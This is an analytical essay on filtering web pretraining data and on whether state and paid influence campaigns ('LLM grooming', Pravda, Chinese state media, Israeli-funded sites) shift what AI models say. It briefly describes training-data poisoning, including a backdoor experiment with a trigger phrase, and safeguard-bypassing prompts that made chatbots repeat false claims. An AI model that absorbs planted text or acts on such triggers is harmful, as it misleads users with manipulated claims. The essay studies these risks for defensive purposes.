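# Telling advocacy from manipulation when choosing the web text that AI models learn from

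## How does web text become training data, and where can a developer reduce a campaign's weight?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT or Claude, gets most of its knowledge from text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicting each next token and adjusting to reduce its errors. Much of this text comes from the public web.

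Influence campaigns also publish on the web. An influence campaign is any organised effort to change what people believe or do, whether open or hidden, honest or not. A health ministry promoting vaccination runs one, and so does a state agency behind a network of fake news sites. A model may pick up a campaign's claims and repeat them to users who don't know where they came from, so developers have a reason to make some text count for less in training, or "downweight" it. Deciding which text to downweight is difficult because almost every campaigner claims to be correcting someone else's misinformation, and downweighting one side of a dispute in effect helps the other.

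What a developer can do depends on the data pipeline, the series of processing steps between the web and the model. Developers already discard text at nearly all of these steps, mostly for reasons unrelated to politics. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give perhaps the fullest public account of a recent pipeline, for a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released together with the training data. Commercial developers tend to disclose far less. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) observe that knowledge of what works is concentrated in a few organisations, many of which keep it to themselves. The Olmo numbers therefore show how such a pipeline works, but they are only a rough guide to what any particular chatbot learned from.

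### Crawling

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages and follows their links to find more. The usual starting point for training data is the archive of crawled pages kept by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that the entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. Common Crawl has about 18 staff, gets most of its money from the Elbaz family's foundation, and gives away more than 10 petabytes of crawled pages. Its archive for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages. According to Common Crawl, a Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had learned from filtered versions of the archive. The archive is not the whole web, though people sometimes take it for that. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes Common Crawl's main crawl engineer, who called the archive "very, very small" next to the number of addresses that exist.

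When choosing pages, Common Crawl favours hosts (roughly, websites) that sit close to many others in the web's network of links. It measures this with harmonic centrality, which is the sum of 1/d over all other hosts, where d is the number of links on the shortest path between the two hosts. Common Crawl considers this harder to game than PageRank, an older measure that spammers can inflate by building clusters of sites that link to one another. That should hinder a campaigner who sets up a hundred sites overnight, but it does little to find good text. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) found almost no relation between how thoroughly Common Crawl covers a host and the share of high-quality pages on it (a rank correlation of −0.08 across 5.7 million hosts).

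Ostendorff also found that roughly half the variation in quality scores is between hosts rather than among pages of the same host, and that three sampled pages predict the quality of a host's other pages well enough to be useful. A developer can therefore rate whole sources with fairly little work, at least for quality as classifiers measure it. Separate evidence is needed to show whether manipulation also clusters by host.

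The least selective method near this end of the pipeline is to exclude a whole site. A developer can refuse to fetch it, or remove it from the archive by its address before anyone looks at the text. Ettinger and colleagues begin their filtering with a blocklist of spam and adult sites. In *CuraWeb* (2026), a training set drawn from twelve years of Common Crawl, a similar list removed about 2.3 billion of 41.4 billion documents. A developer could add the addresses of known campaign sites to such a list without any new technology.

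Site owners can also use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, and Common Crawl's crawler complies. *Consent in Crisis*, by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, examined the largest web sources of three public training sets. It found that by April 2024 nearly 45% of the text from news sites was off limits to at least one AI organisation's crawler, up from 3% a year earlier. Newspapers may want payment for their text, but campaigners want theirs to reach both people and AI models, so they have every reason to allow crawling. In 2026 Common Crawl published a free guide to help site owners stay visible in the crawl, which campaigners can also use.

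### Extraction, language and duplicates

A web page arrives as code, and a program called an extractor pulls out the main text. *AICC* (2025) lists navigation menus, advertisements, sidebars and footers among the things to remove. This material is clutter for a model learning English, but it may be the best evidence of who is behind a page, since the publisher's name or a sponsorship notice often appears in the footer. Processing can also remove other clues. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a pipeline that deletes all web addresses from the text, and *CORTEX* (2026) notes that Resiliparse, the extractor in the Olmo pipeline, does not reliably recover a page's publication date. A developer who wants to know who published a page has to collect that information from the raw archive, before or alongside extraction.

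The choice of extractor also affects which pages survive filtering. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) ran three popular extractors on the same crawl and applied identical filters to the results. Of the pages that survived, only 39% did so with more than one extractor. Developers don't choose extractors for political reasons, but the choice still affects what a model learns from.

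The next step is language identification. Ettinger and colleagues keep only English. The RefinedWeb pipeline, also for English, dropped about half of its documents at this step. Developers of multilingual models need software that can tell many languages apart, but *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight popular tools on web text and found that they still do badly on many languages. Such errors can remove honest pages in small languages, which have little text to lose.

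The developer then removes duplicates, which can reduce a campaign's weight. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents and cut them to 38.8 billion using simple filters, such as those for web address and language. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies, such as an article that appears on several sites with different headers and footers, left 9.8 billion, and removing repeated passages left 9.7 billion. If a campaigner posts one article on a hundred sites, the copies count roughly as one after this step, but a hundred reworded versions might well get through. A news agency's story printed in a hundred newspapers is reduced in the same way, so copying alone is at best a weak hint of coordination.

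### Quality, mixing and the arithmetic of weight

Developers use "quality" in a narrow sense when they filter web text. Ettinger and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise good documents, using mostly chatbot conversations and answers from a forum where people explain things simply as good examples, and a sample of ordinary web text as bad ones. A high score means that a page resembles the good examples. Ostendorff says such scores predict usefulness for training, which is a proxy for results on benchmark tests. They do not measure truth, and they carry social biases. They also depend on the text alone, so fluent, well-organised propaganda is likely to score well.

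Once the web text was scored, Ettinger and colleagues sorted it into 24 topics, including politics, and split each topic into 20 quality tiers. They then set how often each of the 480 bins would appear in training. In their published example, the bottom 40% of a topic is discarded and the top 5% appears seven times. Albalak and colleagues distinguish filtering, which keeps or removes a text, from mixing, which sets how many times it counts, so filtering out a text amounts to giving it a mixing weight of zero.

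One formula covers both. Let n_i be the amount of text from source i and w_i its weight, the average number of times each piece of that text enters training. The source's share of the training text is

s_i = w_i n_i / Σ_j w_j n_j

where the sum runs over all sources, including source i. Suppose a crawl turns up 1,000 pages of equal length on some topic, and 200 of them come from one campaign. With every weight at 1 the campaign has 20% of the topic. Now give its pages a weight of 0.1, in practice by keeping each page with a one-in-ten chance. They count as 20 pages against 800 others, and 20/820 is about 2.4%. The share falls eightfold and not tenfold, because the total has shrunk as well.

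The weight multiplies the ratio of campaign text to other text, so a weight of 0.1 changes it here from 1:4 to 1:40. Downweighting works worst where a campaign is most dominant, which can happen on obscure topics with little reliable text (a "data void"). One campaign might supply 900 of the 1,000 pages on such a topic, and a weight of 0.1 would still leave it with the equivalent of 90 pages against 100, a share of 47%.

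The ordinary pipeline can also raise a campaign's share without anyone intending it. If those 200 pages land in the top quality tier and count seven times while the other 800 count once, the campaign's share becomes 1,400 of 2,200, or 64%. If instead half of the other 800 pages disappear because newspapers have blocked the crawler, its share rises from 20% to a third. Only experiments can show how much a given share changes a model's answers.

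### Training and retrieval

Many chatbots also search the web while they answer, which is called retrieval and is easily confused with training. The system sends a query to a search engine, receives a handful of pages and writes its reply with those pages as input. The model itself does not change. An article published this morning can shape an answer this afternoon without being in a training set, and if the developer blocks the site, it stops influencing answers through search from the next question onward.

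Training is slower than search both to pick up a page and to drop it. The page must be crawled, pass the filters and wait for a new model to be trained. Once a model has learned from the page, developers have no clean way to remove what it learned. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model, including follow-on stages, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors at a time, so developers don't retrain lightly just to change a source's weight. Blocking a site from search doesn't remove what the model already learned from it, and giving the site a low training weight doesn't affect search results. If a chatbot repeats a campaign's claim and links to the campaign's site, retrieval found the page, but the model may also have learned the claim in training. Checking that would require, at a minimum, asking again with search switched off.

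### What a filter could look at

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has already tried filtering by subject. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find and remove documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch with and without the filter. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, where guessing scores 25%, filtering reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the margin over chance, with no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. The researchers chose the classifier's cut-off score to balance safety and usefulness.

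Weapons instructions are easier to identify than influence campaigns. Deciding whether a page explains how to make a nerve agent may take expertise, but it seldom means taking sides in a public dispute. Influence campaigns can be about any subject, such as vaccines, elections or a dam, and honest people write about these subjects too.

*Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) offers a way to sort the possible tests. François, who investigated online campaigns at the company Graphika, separated the manipulative actors behind a campaign from the deceptive behaviour that spreads it (such as automated accounts, or paid engagement that makes a few people look like many) and from the harmful content it carries. One of the paper's examples has all three. In September 2014, a set of Twitter accounts reported a toxic chemical accident in Louisiana. Officials soon recognised the content as a hoax.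 Evidence of deceptive behaviour came later, when it emerged that the accounts had worked together to fake a local panic. Final confirmation of the actor, a Russian "troll farm" called the Internet Research Agency, took a few more years.

Tests of actors and behaviour can be viewpoint-neutral, because a developer can check who is speaking, who pays and whether many outlets act as one without deciding who is right. Content-based tests assess whether the text is true or reliable. Democracy Digest's *A Disinformation ABC* reports that the working group that published François's paper advised policymakers to focus on bad actors and deceptive behaviour, and to avoid decisions based on content, much of which may be protected speech.

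That advice was for social media and does not carry over easily to web archives. François stressed that a platform can see much more of actors and behaviour than any outsider can, and a developer working from a web archive is an outsider. The developer has a web address and some text, and extraction often removes the clues to who published it. The pipeline discards most of the information needed for tests that avoid taking sides, and working from what remains makes it tempting to judge who is right.

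Declining to filter doesn't avoid the problem either, because a weight of 1 for every source gives the most influence over each topic to whoever publishes most about it. In any case, nobody trains that way. The crawl order, the extractor, the language tool and the quality classifier all change the weights before anyone thinks about campaigns. Ettinger and colleagues tuned their topic mix for benchmark results, which greatly increased the share of science and software and reduced that of other subjects. Giving manipulative text a lower weight would be another such choice, but this one requires the developer to say what manipulation is.

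## Do influence campaigns change what models say?

A developer needs such a definition only if campaigns affect models. The most direct way to find out would be to train a large model twice, once with a campaign's text and once without it, and compare the answers. That costs too much for nearly all researchers, and commercial developers keep their training details secret, so the evidence is less direct. Some researchers search public training sets for a campaign's text, look for traces of it in finished models, or give small models extra training on it. Others ask chatbots questions and read the answers. Many chatbots search the web as they answer, so these tests often measure retrieval and provide little evidence about training.

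### Chinese state media in training data

The most thorough work on training is *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), a set of six studies in *Nature*, five of them about China. The researchers studied "state-coordinated media", meaning news text that a government scripts or selects, whether or not readers know. They avoid the word "propaganda" because people often use it just to discredit the other side's media. They had two collections of state-coordinated text. One held 530,694 articles from commercial and party newspapers that they could trace to government scripts. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying Xi Jinping Thought.

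They looked for this material in CulturaX, a public training set that is derived from Common Crawl and has about 189 million Chinese-language documents. They compared the runs of five words in each pair of documents and scored their similarity from 0, for no runs in common, to 1, for all the same runs in the same proportions. They counted a score of 0.2 or higher as a match because human readers generally suspected copying at that level.

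About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The rate was higher among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the name, while pages about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. The researchers point out that the matching documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That comparison is a little unfair because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but counts Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

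Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so a developer who blocked all those domains would miss the other 88%. Removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem either. CulturaX had already been deduplicated, yet 3.1 million of its pages matched a pool of about 730,000 articles, or more than four pages per article. Many of the people who posted those pages may just have been quoting the news, and some may have quoted it to disagree.

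The contents of CulturaX, a public dataset, don't show what OpenAI or Anthropic used. To test commercial models, Waight and colleagues picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated text from other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words and checked how closely it reproduced the rest. Five OpenAI and Anthropic models closely reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from elsewhere on the Chinese web. The researchers estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the others, so the models weren't simply finding them easier to guess. This is good evidence that the models had seen the phrases in training. It doesn't show how much state text they had seen, because the researchers deliberately chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorise. Completing a slogan also doesn't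 show that a model favours the party that wrote it.

Only one of the six studies changed the training data. It used Llama 2 13b, a fairly small model that Meta released for others to modify and had trained on very little Chinese text. The researchers gave copies of the model extra pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. Every copy then got the same English training in following instructions. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether each copy's answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of a version without the extra pretraining.

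After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. It would have done so about half the time if the extra text had made no difference. The original model called China an autocracy, and it still did after training on 64,000 ordinary web pages. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it denied this and called the country a democracy. The effect also carried over to other languages, most strongly to those that share written characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

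All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so part of the effect comes from reading any Chinese text. The part due to government scripting is the gap between the scripted articles and the other two kinds, which is smaller than the 80% suggests. The 80% also measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. The training conditions also favoured a large effect. The scripted articles came last in pretraining, when text tends to have more influence, and were the only text the model was trained on during that stage. In CulturaX, such text is mixed with sixty times as much other Chinese text. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 but say they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a plain-language account by the same team, also urges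 caution on this point.

Commercial models that learned from such text should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language each had come from. The assistants rated the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China, compared with 52.8%, or about chance, on other questions. With a language model as the judge, the figure for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions that users had typed into ChatGPT and two Chinese question-and-answer sites gave similar results.

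This comparison is limited because Chinese-language writing might be friendlier to China for reasons that have little to do with the state. People everywhere may write more warmly about their own country. The sixth study helps address this by covering 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so one government's media policy affects most of the text in that language. The less press freedom a country had, the more its own language produced answers favourable to those in power, compared with English. In the freest countries there was little difference, or the national language was slightly harsher. Ordinary patriotism would explain that pattern only if it were strongest where the press is least free. The same trend did not appear when models were asked about the United States and China in each language, so these languages don't just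 make models more flattering about politics in general.

This is still a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, some of which might affect what people write online. The age of the models is less of a worry, because Messing (2026), one of the team, reran the main tests on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). The newer models also completed more of the official phrases than the older ones.

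Waight and colleagues concede that none of the six studies is decisive, that each has other possible explanations, and that they measured state coordination imperfectly. Their collections contain only some of the text that the government shaped directly and almost none of what it shaped indirectly, for example through self-censorship, so 1.64% is probably too low. They argue that media control explains all six results better than any alternative, and this seems right. They have shown that state-coordinated text is common in an open training set, that commercial models learned some of it, and that it can shift a small model's answers. Nobody outside the companies can yet measure how much of the gap between languages in a commercial model comes from that text.

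### The Pravda network and "LLM grooming"

Russia's Pravda network may have been built for machines to read, unlike the scripted articles that Chinese newspapers print for Chinese readers. It is a large group of websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. It is unrelated to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. The network started in April 2022, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat and identified its administrator as TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard counted 150 domains aimed at 49 countries in March 2025. By November that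 year, a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) put the figures at about 182 domains and 74 countries.

The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but hardly anyone reads them. One of its English sites had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the likely audience was AI models. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing so much text that large language models (LLMs) come to reproduce a particular worldview.

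The evidence for this purpose is circumstantial. The network's millions of unread articles are consistent with it, but a contractor paid per article might produce the same output. John Mark Dougan, an American who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a round table there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", though nobody has shown that he runs the network. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their own influence to justify their budgets.

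Whatever the aim, the Pravda network's articles have begun to reach Common Crawl, the web archive that many developers start from when they collect training data. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, searched the archive for pages from the network's main English site. The archive held 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site's robots.txt file makes the pages easy to collect, because it allows crawlers and points them to a full list.

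Forty thousand pages is about 0.002% of a single monthly crawl, but they could still be a large share of the text on a narrow subject that few others write about. DFRLab predicts that they will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers on Russian foreign policy, but the audit could not test this. The researchers used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without the usual chatbot training, which makes it easier to see what the model has memorised. Its training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

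The audit did find other state material in that model. When the researchers gave the model the opening sentence of a January 2023 RT article, it reproduced the rest almost word for word. The article repeated a false claim about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023. RT is openly a Russian state outlet, so getting this text into Llama did not require a hidden network.

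A covert campaign did worse in the same test. Doppelgänger is a long-running Russian operation best known for imitating the websites of Western newspapers. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages of one of its sites, RRN, during 2023, but the researchers could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. DFRLab takes this as a sign that Meta's filters or other processing kept the site out. That may be right, but models memorise only a small part of their training data, and repeated text best. RRN pages could therefore have been in the training data and influenced Llama even if it can't reproduce them.

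Glassbridge failed for a more mundane reason. Google uses this name for a network of Chinese public relations firms that pass Chinese state media off as independent local news. Their sites load the article text only when a browser runs the page's code. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run that code, so the archived pages that DFRLab checked contained no article text. The sites also carry paid press releases as ordinary text, and Llama had memorized some of these. It could reproduce, nearly verbatim, a release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War. But the release also went out through PR Newswire, a commercial distributor, so Llama may well have learned it there instead.

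Campaign text can also reach training data through respectable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's pages cited in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users write under one another's posts. A developer who blocks every Pravda domain will still collect Wikipedia sentences based on Pravda pages.

At least one developer has acted without waiting for proof. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual European model whose makers removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from the training data. One reason they give is the suspected attempt to flood training data. As far as they know, nobody had filtered training data in this way before.

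A model's origin alone is a poor guide to how it will behave, though. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested open-weight models that developers had adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users. When asked in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least and the Russian-oriented model resisted it most. They attribute this to the mix of training text, the languages it covered and the format of the prompts.

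### What chatbots repeat when they search the web

Most public alarm about the Pravda network comes from a single finding, NewsGuard's March 2025 report that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard asked each chatbot about 15 of these claims in three ways, as a neutral user, as a user who already believes the claim, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% gave no useful answer.

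Many readers took this as a finding about training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the articles had "made their way into the bots' training data". NewsGuard is partly to blame, because its report opens by saying that the network infiltrates chatbots' "retrieved data" but later explains grooming as a way to saturate training data. Its evidence is about retrieval. In 56 of the answers, chatbots linked directly to Pravda articles. One chatbot cited a Pravda article of 20 February 2025 about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump, and NewsGuard published its report on 6 March. No developer crawls the web, filters the text and trains a new model in two weeks, so the chatbot must have found the article by searching.

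Alyukov and colleagues ran a similar test on 22 April 2025 and got a very different result. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a much larger test, in which an automated system wrote 6,000 questions based on Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine and put them to five models.

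| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | Greene and Shapiro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 | December 2026 |
| Models or chatbots | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Questions | 45, on 15 false claims | 13 | 6,000 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 | nearly 90,000 |
| Answers in line with the campaign | 33.55% | 5% | under 10% |
| Answers linking to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% | some, but far fewer than to reliable news |

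The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference between the two 2025 tests. One of NewsGuard's prompts was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that the Ukrainian president had banned Trump's social network. The app had never been available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise. Alyukov and colleagues asked *whether* Zelensky had banned it, and requested a yes or no. They also left out prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, which NewsGuard had used in some cases. A chatbot that produces misinformation when someone demands it has a real weakness, but we can't infer from this what an ordinary user will see.

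Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of withholding its full prompts and of counting answers as misinformation even when they flagged the claim as disinformation. The second complaint is only partly fair, because NewsGuard put debunks in a separate category. However, it did count an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with just a warning to be careful.

The lower figure has weaknesses too. The 416 answers come from 13 questions, so one question that every chatbot got wrong every time would have added almost eight percentage points. The test also took place several weeks after NewsGuard's report made headlines, by which time fact-checkers had written about some of the claims and developers had had time to block the sites. Greene and Shapiro avoid the problem of small samples, and their result is much closer to the lower figure. The rate was lower still for ordinary questions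 about Ukraine, and more than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also included a challenge to it.

Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, concluding that the chatbots cited Pravda because they had found nothing better. All 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrow questions. Of these, 14 came from prompts borrowed from NewsGuard, and 20 came from the team's own questions about obscure claims, such as one that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. General questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced no Pravda links. The team argues that if grooming worked, links to Pravda would turn up across all kinds of questions.

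The pattern fits both explanations, which weakens this argument. Even a deliberate and successful campaign would show up first on obscure topics, where it has the least competition. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids on purpose, but think it unlikely here, because the network translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish and doesn't concentrate on neglected subjects. That is a reasonable point about the network's intentions, but the links can still harm the user who gets them. The risk on such topics can be high. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found much higher rates when it tested them specifically.

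Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These citations were most common on well-documented topics, so data voids can't explain all of them. They also didn't increase before the vote, as they might have if someone had been running an operation against the election. The researchers, who work at a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, mainly blame the way the assistants select sources. A search in Russian finds Russian pages, many of which the Russian state publishes.

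Pravda accounted for only 1% of the hostile-state citations in that study. Nearly all the rest went to overt Russian state media and institutions. The assistants rarely told users that a source was state-affiliated, although their answers were generally factual. An assistant can cite a source without repeating its falsehoods, so the 34.6% is not comparable to NewsGuard's 33%.

Claims from some covert outlets do appear in models' answers. The British think tank Demos studied 3,000 answers from five models and found that about one in six supported or amplified claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Another 31% used the claims without mentioning their source. The foundation is a Russian group that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and that the EU has sanctioned. Demos attributes part of the problem to false stories that campaigners place on credible-looking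 sites for search-connected chatbots to find.

Changing the training data would do little about any of this, because the chatbots mostly found these claims by searching.

### How much intent matters

The evidence that training changes a model's answers is strongest for Chinese state media, whose writers were almost certainly not thinking about AI when they wrote most of it. Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, and Good Authority reports no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to shape models. The Pravda network may well be trying to, but so far it has affected answers mainly through search. Its pages are in Common Crawl, but no one has yet shown that training on them changed a model's answers.

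This is plausible because pretraining does not take into account why someone wrote a text. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot on a subject, uses consistent wording for its key ideas, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and mostly spoken in one country. A government that controls its newspapers meets these conditions without trying to. Glassbridge's operators, by contrast, wanted readers abroad, and the design of their websites kept their text out of the archive.

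Intent matters more for predicting future campaigns. Researchers have shown in experiments that planting text in training data can change how a model behaves. A campaigner who wants to influence models can learn from failures like Glassbridge's, and has more to gain as more people get their news from chatbots. Developers therefore have reason to watch for deliberate attempts even though their effect through training is still unproven.

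But manipulation and honest persuasion can both be intended to influence models, and both can succeed. Waight and colleagues also ran a small study of public health communication, covering 41 vaccine schedules across more than 59 countries. The results strongly suggested that health authorities influence models by the same route as state media. A developer who downweighted text just because it shifts a model's answers would have to downweight the vaccine schedules too.

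## If every side says it is correcting misinformation, what makes a campaign manipulative?

A health ministry correcting a vaccine myth and a state agency spreading one can both say they are correcting misinformation. Two recent campaigns show how hard it is to tell the difference. Israel paid for both, and the people running them wrote partly for AI models and disclosed the sponsor to any reader who looked for it.

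### Clock Tower X

In 2025 Israel's foreign ministry hired Clock Tower X, the company of Brad Parscale, a former manager of Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. The terms are public because the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political or publicity work for foreign governments to register and label their material. Parscale's company promised websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations" (GPT is the kind of model behind ChatGPT). According to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war messaging*, paid advertising by the company must produce at least 50 million views a month, and Israel judges the work by "sentiment movement" among the people the campaign reaches. The contract also provides for placing the messages with Salem Media Network, where Parscale is an executive.

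Reports of the contract's price vary. Shaw (2026), in *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran*, reports that it was $6 million, raised to $9 million in December 2025. Drop Site News, an investigative outlet, later reported $46.5 million.

The company runs at least 11 sites. Paxpoint presents Israel as committed to peace, Justorium covers law, and Truth About Iran criticises Iran. Two more, Fact Signal and Feeding You Fiction, look like fact-checking sites. Every site carries a statement that Clock Tower X runs it "on behalf of the State of Israel". Shaw found that after Israel and the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, the network published articles claiming that Iranians had celebrated the strikes and others linking anti-war protesters to Chinese Communist Party funding.

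Parscale denies running a foreign influence campaign. He told the Examiner that his team was "identifying and addressing demonstrably false claims by Iran", and that its FARA filings disclosed everything the newspaper thought it had uncovered. Asked whether it was ironic for a foreign-funded network to complain about foreign influence, he said pointing out disinformation while correcting it was not ironic. Craig Holman, a lobbying expert at the watchdog group Public Citizen, told the newspaper that Israel's current efforts to influence American policy and opinion were "anything but normal lobbying activity". He said he had never heard of a lobbyist manipulating search results this way.

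Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes how Market Brew, a company in which Parscale's firm invests, built an imitation AI platform and tested which pages it would pick up. Pages with solid sources, a factual tone and tight organisation did best. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, says that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, and that the aim is to make sure "your facts are eligible" when someone asks a question.

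Evidence that this works is thin. Neither Axios nor the Examiner could get a chatbot to cite the sites. But when Drop Site asked the AI search engine Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel benefits the United States, it answered "yes", with a Clock Tower X site as its top source. Perplexity retrieved that site to answer the question, so the result doesn't show whether the sites affect models through training.

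A more widely quoted figure does concern training data. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) reports, without giving a source, that seven of the sites appeared 294 times in Common Crawl's July index. Drop Site had described a similar count a month earlier, in an article whose opening appears on the Quincy Institute's site as *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots How to Talk About Gaza*. According to a Portuguese version, Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026), Drop Site asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to query Common Crawl's monthly archives, then checked a sample of the results by hand. The index is public, so anyone can repeat the search.

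A monthly crawl holds about two billion pages, so 294 captures are roughly one in seven million. The total over several months may be larger, because Common Crawl fetches only some of a site's known pages in each crawl. Drop Site calls the captures "a drop in the bucket", but adds that a very small number of documents may be enough to manipulate a chatbot. In the best-known experiments behind that idea, Souly and colleagues (2025) used about 250 documents to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Changing models' answers about Gaza is a different task, and models are trained on an enormous amount of other text about it. A capture in the archive shows only that the text was available to developers.

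### The Hanover Institute

The second campaign looks more like scholarship. Between 6 and 14 August 2026, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy published 124 reports totaling more than 560,000 words, by the Guardian's count. All but one of the headlines open with a question like those people type into chatbots, such as "Is Israel Carrying Out a Genocide in Gaza?" The reports have no bylines. The Guardian found no named staff, no address and no sign that the institute is a legal entity anywhere.

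Piro, a New York production company, distributes the reports for the Israeli government's advertising agency. It has filed them with the Justice Department, and a label at the bottom of every page names Piro and the agency. Invoices in the filings total $1 million. Piro also sells a service that it describes on its website as writing "content engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility".

404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* quotes the institute's defence of its missing bylines. On its about page, the institute says that anonymity is a convention among institutional publishers and protects against harassment, and that "a finding should stand or fall on its sources". On this view, the label and the public register provide accountability. Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, says the company was hired to publish accurate facts and "to counter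 misinformation about Israel with verifiable information". The Israeli foreign ministry says the state conducts no influence operations in the United States and carefully follows American law.

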